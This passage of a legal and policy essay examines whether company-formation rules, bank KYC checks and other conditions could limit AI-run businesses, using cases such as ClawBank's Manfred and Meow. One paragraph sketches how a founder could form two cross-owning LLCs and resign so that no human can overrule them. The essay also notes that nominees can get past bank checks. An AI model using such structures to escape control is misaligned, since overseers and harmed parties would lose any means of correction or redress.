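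The EU plans to offer fast online incorporation under a common set of rules. This would make companies easier to form, but it could also help governments coordinate, because a requirement for an identified human in the common rules would apply in every member state. Founders could still avoid it by choosing a national form of company, unless member states added the same requirement to those forms.

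### Conditions set by the place of business

Founders can choose where to incorporate an AI-run company more freely than they can choose where its customers live. Preventing such companies from forming at all would require nearly every jurisdiction to act, but a single government can keep them out of its own market. A company may therefore stay registered in one small jurisdiction but lose the right to do business in the United States or the EU.

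LoPucki accepts that governments can seize assets within their borders and make foreign companies meet conditions before operating there, but considers the existing conditions too weak to matter. California, for example, applies some of its own corporate law to companies that operate mainly in the state, but these rules cover matters such as shareholders' meetings and the election of directors. They hardly affect a company whose directors are nominees following a program's instructions.

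This is a good criticism of California's rule, but it doesn't show that a stricter one would fail. Japan's company law, which LoPucki cites, bars a foreign company from trading continuously in Japan if its head office is there or its main purpose is to do business there. A founder who wants to serve mainly Japanese customers therefore gains little by incorporating in the Cayman Islands.

*Centros* is also evidence that such conditions work. Few continental founders used British companies while their home courts could refuse to recognise them. Their use surged after the European Court took that power away. Since Britain left the EU, courts in Germany and Austria have ruled that British companies no longer have the right to operate there on EU terms. A German court could now hold the owner of a firm like Munich Stylist personally liable for its debts. Founders can still use companies from EU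 countries with no minimum capital, such as Ireland and Cyprus. LoPucki thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives Delaware companies similar rights in Germany, so a government that wanted to close every route might have to renegotiate treaties.

Founders can avoid a ban by incorporating elsewhere more easily than they can avoid a fee. US states already charge out-of-state companies about as much to register to do business there as they charge to form a new company. If Ohio raised both fees to $500, a founder who formed an LLC in Wyoming and registered it in Ohio would pay Ohio's $500 as well as Wyoming's fee. The higher fees would not deter someone who wanted a thousand empty companies, because a company that does no business in Ohio does not have to register there.

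The main weakness is enforcement. EU rules required Munich Stylist to register a branch in Germany, but it had not done so more than a year after it was formed. Becht and colleagues think only a fraction of such companies registered. A small firm can trade for years without officials noticing that it was incorporated abroad.

A condition works better when it has to be checked by someone the company depends on. Banks can refuse to open an account until they know who owns the company, wherever it was formed. Most US states do not let an out-of-state company bring a lawsuit until it registers, which matters to any company that sells on credit and may have to sue for payment. Since 2022, an overseas company that wants to buy land in the United Kingdom has had to register its beneficial owners first. These checks would miss a company that sells online from abroad and needs no local account, court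 or land, though it would still need a way to collect payment from its customers.

American states also face a constitutional limit. They may not exclude companies incorporated elsewhere if doing so would interfere with interstate commerce, which includes an online shop's sales across state lines. LoPucki notes that the Delaware Supreme Court has held that the Constitution requires states to follow the internal affairs doctrine, and that the US Supreme Court has come close to saying the same. Congress has much more freedom to set conditions for the whole country.

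### The American rule that applies only to foreign companies

The Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law, already imposes one such condition by generally requiring foreign companies registered in a US state to report their foreign owners. A company owned only by "US persons", which include American citizens, has no owners to report, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026).

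Suppose one person owns a company that sells phone cases to Americans through an online shop run by an AI system. Unless another exemption applies, the rule works as follows.

| Where the company was formed | Owner | Does the company report the owner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cayman Islands, registered in Ohio | A Brazilian living in Brazil | Yes |
| Cayman Islands, registered in Ohio | An American | No |
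| Cayman Islands, not registered in any US state | A Brazilian living in Brazil | No |
| Wyoming | A Brazilian living in Brazil | No |

The first row shows that a government can require an owner's name as a condition of doing business, whatever the law where the company was formed. The Brazilian owner in the last row can avoid this by incorporating inside the United States for about $100. Congress could remove the incentive to do so by requiring the same report from every company that does business in the country, wherever it was formed.

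A cap on the number of companies per person could work in a similar way. If it counted every company a resident controlled, including those formed abroad, a founder in Ohio could not avoid it by filing in Wyoming or the Cayman Islands. The United States already requires many residents who control foreign corporations to report them for tax purposes. The cap would not apply to founders who live abroad, or to a ring of companies whose founder has withdrawn. For those companies, the government would still depend on the conditions it set for doing business in its market.

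## Does an AI system need a company of its own?

Rules on how companies are formed and where they may trade limit AI systems only to the extent that those systems need companies. LoPucki argues that software needs a company to take part in the ordinary economy. But it could use an existing company or one that someone else controls. In the best-known cases of 2026, AI agents filed papers or ran businesses, but nobody has shown that any of them escaped human control.

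### Software without a legal identity

LoPucki accepts that software could do enormous damage without a company, for example by disabling computers or publishing stolen secrets. But it would have more trouble spending stolen money. Dealing with other criminals is risky and inefficient, so criminals launder their money into the lawful economy, usually through companies. Software without a company would be "confined to the underworld". It could hold a fortune in bitcoin but could not own a building, use a bank or go to court.

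A company lets software deal lawfully with business people, who are used to companies whose owners they have never met. LoPucki cites a 2015 report that buyers had used shell companies in three-quarters of Los Angeles home purchases above $5 million over the previous three years. The sellers evidently did not insist on knowing who owned the companies.

This argument shows that software needs access to a legal identity, but not that it needs one of its own, because a company that humans own can hold the same building and bring the same lawsuit. Software without a company can also do more now than LoPucki expected, because cryptocurrency pays for more lawful services than it did in 2018.

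### Working inside a company that people already own

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Quinn describes the shop as an experiment, begun in April 2026, to see how much of a retail business AI can manage alone. A shop needs premises, suppliers and a payroll, which LoPucki thinks require a legal identity. Luna can use the legal identity of the business that people set up for it, and those people can presumably overrule Luna or close the shop.

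A limit on new companies would not affect AI systems that work inside existing ones. A retailer with 500 branches could put an AI manager in each of them without filing anything. Existing companies can also become AI-run without any change that would appear in a company registry. Delaware has more than two million registered entities. If 1% of them handed their daily decisions to software, there would be more than 20,000 additional AI-run companies without any new ones being formed.

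People who run several AI agents may still want a company for each. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, gives three reasons. Bookkeeping is simpler, because nobody has to divide shared costs between agents. A lawsuit over one agent's mistake normally reaches only that agent's company. And a hacked or malfunctioning agent can lose only the money in its own account. Crawford writes for Meow, a financial technology firm that sells these companies and accounts, but concedes that one company is enough for someone who runs a single agent, or several that offer the same product to the same customers.

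The second reason is that a separate company limits how much the owner can lose when an agent causes harm, which also limits how much the victim can recover. Suppose a founder has ten agents, each with $20,000, and one of them causes $150,000 of damage. If all ten work in one company, the victim can collect the full $150,000 from the company's $200,000. If each has its own company, the victim can collect only $20,000, unless a court disregards the separation between the companies.

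The demand for new companies comes largely from owners who want to divide their risks, and much less because the software requires them. If forming companies became expensive, many owners would probably put more agents in each company. AI systems might do about as much business as before, but victims would have more assets to claim against.

### Buying a company instead of forming one

A shelf company is formed in advance and kept unused until someone buys it. An AI system's owner could buy one, or a business that has stopped trading. *Introducing /llc* (Dorje, 2026) advertises that incorporating AI-run businesses makes them easy to sell, since the seller only has to transfer the shares.

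Sales of existing companies weaken any limit that applies only at formation. Dealers could form thousands of companies before a cap took effect and sell them afterwards, at prices that would rise as new companies became scarcer. Buyers could also take over unwanted companies, of which the UK registrar struck off 174,269 in the six months to September 2026. If buyers had taken over a tenth of these, they would have acquired about 17,000 companies without any new incorporations. Most buyers would prefer an unused company, though, because an abandoned one may come with debts.

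A company's federal tax number also stays with it when it is sold. The new owner has to tell the IRS within 60 days that the responsible party has changed, but doesn't need a new number, so the limit of one new number a day does not apply. If the company already has a bank account, the bank checked the previous owners when it opened the account. It may not learn about the sale until the new owner reports it or an unusual payment prompts a review.

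A cap on how many companies one person may control at a time would cover purchases as well as formations, provided that buyers had to report their purchases. Wyoming does not collect owners' names even at formation, so it has no ownership record to update when a company is sold.

### Holding cryptocurrency with no company

An AI system that can use a cryptographic key can hold and send cryptocurrency, because the network doesn't check who is using the key. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* describes a product that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched in February 2026 to let AI agents operate outside the banking system. In June, Coinbase added another service that connects an AI agent to an existing customer's account. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the customer can let the agent trade from the main balance or confine it to a separate portfolio, and can ask it for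 a single recommendation or let it run a strategy alone. The service also supports x402, a standard for payments between machines, so an agent can buy online services as it needs them.

The June service is like Andon Market in that the agent acts through a person who already has an account. An agent that keeps its own key is closer to the independent software that worries LoPucki. It could pay for computing and data and sell its work online without a company, so a fee or cap on incorporation would not affect it.

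Its position would be precarious, however. Issuers of the main stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of the dollar, can freeze a wallet, and thieves can drain one. According to Rentier Digital, an attack in April 2026 on the software that routed an AI agent's payments drained $500,000 from a wallet. A person or company that loses money this way can go to court, but software with no owner can't. LoPucki's point about lawsuits therefore still holds, even where the point about payments no longer does.

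### Who pays when there is no entity

An AI system with no company of its own can still cause losses, and courts then look for a person or organisation behind it. In 2022 the AI system on Air Canada's website wrongly told a man in British Columbia that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. *Principals* (D’Souza, 2026) recounts that the airline denied responsibility for the answer. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect treating the system as "a separate legal entity", called this remarkable and made the airline pay.

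Finding someone to pay is harder when a loose group runs the software. The founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform first operated it through an LLC. In 2021 they handed it to Ooki DAO, a group with no registered legal form, whose token holders voted on changes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO for offering illegal trades. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in June 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment ordering it to pay a penalty of more than $640,000.

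BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) points out that the judgment treated a DAO as a "person" for enforcement, which made it liable without giving it any of the benefits of a company. This understates the consequences for the humans. The CFTC argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association and that the token holders who voted were its members. It had already settled with the two founders and their LLC for $250,000, in an order that held the founders personally responsible, as members, for the association's violations. Abandoning the LLC had therefore removed some of the founders' protection from the regulator.

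A default judgment is weak authority because nobody argued the other side. The CFTC could also describe the voters in that case as members, whereas a program launched by one person has no members. The regulator or victim would then have to pursue whoever launched it, under the ordinary law of negligence or agency. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* applies the law of agency to a program that manages its user's email and negotiates contracts while the user sleeps. Under that law, a party that authorises another to pursue a goal on its behalf normally has to honour the resulting deals.

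A person who launches an AI system without a company therefore faces unlimited liability, if anyone can find them. This gives an honest founder a good reason to pay a formation fee, but much less reason to a founder who expects to remain anonymous.

### Who signed for Manfred?

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio and said the agent had acted without any direct instruction. The news site CoinDesk covered the announcement the same day. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company had a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said this was the first time, to ClawBank's knowledge,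 that an AI agent had started and completed the formation of its own corporation.

Accounts of the case differ on what part a human played. BlockEden.xyz reports that no human signed the founding documents. Rentier Digital's article reports that Conder signed as the LLC's "legal guarantor", a role that LLC law does not require, but includes no document to support this. Claw Times mentions no signatory and reports that Manfred went through every step without human direction. All three accounts depend heavily on what ClawBank chose to announce.

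The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires one or more "persons" to sign an LLC's articles and a statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent, to accept the appointment in writing. A company can probably be the person who signs. A form that the Ohio Secretary of State (2019) used before the current law let a representative sign for a business, but required the signer to certify that "he or she" had the authority. Conder could therefore have signed personally or on behalf of his existing firm, Fraction Software LLC. Even if Manfred typed the name into the form, it had to be a real person's name.

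The tax number is stronger evidence that a human was involved. BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred applied through the IRS website and received the number in seconds. The online application requires the taxpayer number of a natural person who controls the company. Manfred's application therefore either named a human, whom the IRS regards as the one in control, or contained a false statement. BlockEden.xyz also writes that "There is no Manfred passport," so the bank would have needed a human's identity documents too.

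Conder is the obvious candidate for all three roles, but ClawBank's announcements don't confirm this. Aineko's articles are a public record in Ohio and would show who signed them, but the tax application is confidential. JBizNews reports that Manfred's online manifesto mentioned a bank account before the Ohio registration. If so, that account must have belonged to someone other than Aineko LLC.

Later events suggest that Conder still directs the project. In July, ClawBank announced that two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract with each other for a logo. According to Unchained, Conder said the exchange was unscripted and that he had given the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Conder therefore decided that there should be a deal, while the agents chose the product and the terms.

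### What Meow and Naïve require from a human

Two firms now sell what ClawBank demonstrated, and their instructions are clearer about the human's part. Naïve, a start-up, launched its formation service on 2 May 2026. The first step in its process is to "complete KYC for all founders" (KYC, or "know your customer", is the financial industry's term for identity checks), although its co-founder, Dorje, complains that older services keep a human founder involved. The AI agent can submit the company's name, state, address and line of business only after each founder has opened a link and proved their identity. Naïve passes the filing to Doola, one of the older services that Dorje criticises.

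Dorje says an AI agent can legally form an LLC if the party behind the filing is "a properly verified human or entity". Formation takes one to three business days in Wyoming, and the tax number usually arrives within two more. Dorje suggests that customers could "spawn a fleet of single-purpose companies" or set up a disposable LLC for a risky experiment, and mentions no limit on how many companies one verified founder may form.

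Meow had let AI agents open business bank accounts since April, and added company formation on 28 May. The customer starts a conversation with an AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT, "answers the four questions (entity type, state, name, beneficial owner)", in Crawford's words, and proves their identity through Plaid, a financial data firm. Crawford says the whole process takes about fifteen minutes for a Delaware LLC. That probably counts only the customer's own time, since the fast service LoPucki found in Delaware took an hour and cost $1,000.

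The human also decides what the agent may do with the money. Arvanaghi (2026) promises in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that "By default, agents cannot move money unilaterally." The customer can switch wire transfers on or off, set daily limits and require approval for particular payments. A customer could presumably set these limits so high that they never restricted the agent, but could also lower them again.

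Crawford expects each further company to take another fifteen minutes, but the IRS would make one person wait a day for each tax number. The estimate also leaves out the state's charges. Twenty agents in twenty Delaware LLCs would cost their owner $8,000 a year in tax. A founder with profitable agents might pay that gladly, but the tax would discourage the disposable experiments that Naïve advertises.

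### Filing, managing and controlling

An AI system can complete the forms that create a company, make the company's everyday decisions, and hold power that no human can take back. News coverage of these cases often treats the three as one achievement, so the table separates them.

| Case | Did an AI system file the papers? | Does an AI system manage the business? | Can a human take back control? |
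| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manfred (Aineko LLC) | Yes, according to ClawBank, though someone had to be the signatory | Only slight evidence so far | Probably |
| Naïve's customers | Yes, after the founders prove their identity | If the customer wants it to | Yes, in the normal case |
| Meow's customers | Yes, with the customer's answers | Within limits the customer sets | Yes |
| Andon Market | Not part of the experiment | Yes | Presumably |

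Manfred is evidence about whether an AI system can handle paperwork, and Andon Market is evidence about whether one can manage a business. Neither shows an AI system in lasting control. That would take something like Bayern's procedure, in which the founder withdraws and leaves a company that no human can overrule. A founder could try this with a pair of LLCs formed through Naïve by passing the identity check, making each LLC the owner of the other, and then resigning from both. The formation service would still have a verified human on file, but that human would no longer have any power over the companies.

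This combination matters for the law on algorithmic entities but has little effect on the number of AI-run companies. Meow's typical customer owns each LLC through a parent company and collects the profits, so it has no reason to leave.

### Where a limit would restrict AI systems most

A founder who wants an AI-run online shop may have to satisfy five organisations: the registry, the IRS, a bank, a payment firm and a computing provider. In Wyoming, the bank is usually the first to demand proof that a human is behind the company.

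In March 2026 Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that AI agents cannot open bank accounts because they fail these checks, according to Rentier Digital. Manfred had an account less than two months later, but most likely because a human passed the check. The case is therefore better read as support for Armstrong, although the article presents it as a way past the problem. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a post by a venture capital fund that welcomes the technology, states, "The agent isn't the legal account holder." Armstrong has a commercial interest in the subject, because Coinbase sells AI agents an alternative to banks. He has also predicted that AI agents will "very soon" outnumber humans in making online transactions, according to TradeBytes (2026). Both of his statements can be true if most of those agents use cryptocurrency or somebody else's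 account.

US banks ask for more than most registries do. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* says the bank needs government photo identification for everyone authorised to sign, and must verify anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of the company. Federal rules also require the company to name one individual with significant responsibility for managing it, even if no owner reaches 25%. A ring of companies with no humans in it could not truthfully give a bank this information, even though it could file truthful articles in Wyoming.

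Banks also have more reason than registries to be careful. A registry earns a fee from each company and rarely suffers when one turns out to be a fraud, whereas a bank that ignores money laundering can face large fines. A bank also sees the company's payments while the account is open, so it can notice a supposed phone-case shop that receives deposits from hundreds of strangers and sends the money abroad the same day. It can then freeze the account, which stops the company's business much faster than a court could dissolve the company.

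Some banks are strict enough to turn away ordinary businesses. HEVN, a start-up that sells accounts to international companies, complains in its profile on start-up investor Y Combinator's website that opening an account in Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates takes 2 to 20 weeks, that founders have to fly in to prove their identity, and that banks freeze accounts after a first international transfer. HEVN has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but if the complaint is even half right, banks there slow down AI-run companies, and all others, far more than a $100 fee does.

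Bank checks still miss a lot. LoPucki describes companies as an essential tool for money launderers, which would be unlikely if banks reliably refused shell companies. A paid nominee can open an account with a real passport, and software can then operate it. Competition also weakens the checks, as it weakens company law. HEVN promises accounts in one day and plans to offer insured US accounts to companies without a tax number.

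Banks check who a customer is but not how many companies the customer has. Meow encourages customers to open a new account for every agent, and a bank that has already verified someone has little reason to refuse an account to their fortieth profitable company. A government could make banks enforce a cap, but each bank sees only its own accounts, so a person could open five accounts at each of twenty banks unless the banks shared their records.

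Payment firms can be stricter in one way, because many online shops depend on them to accept cards. Stripe, a large payment firm that also forms companies, requires every founder who uses its formation service to be at least 18 and reserves the right to approve each company first. Losing card payments would ruin most shops that sell to the public, but it would matter less to an AI agent that sells data to other agents and takes payment through x402.

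Computing is the only one of the five that every AI system needs, whether it has its own company, works inside someone else's or has none. A cloud provider could switch a system off within minutes. But it would have trouble telling which of its customers' programs were managing companies, and requiring it to inspect them all would intrude on many ordinary businesses. A founder could also buy the hardware instead of renting it. In 2018 LoPucki put the price of a computer that could run an adapted copy of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, at $500,000 to $1 million. Today anyone can download a more capable model and run it on a machine that costs a small fraction of that.
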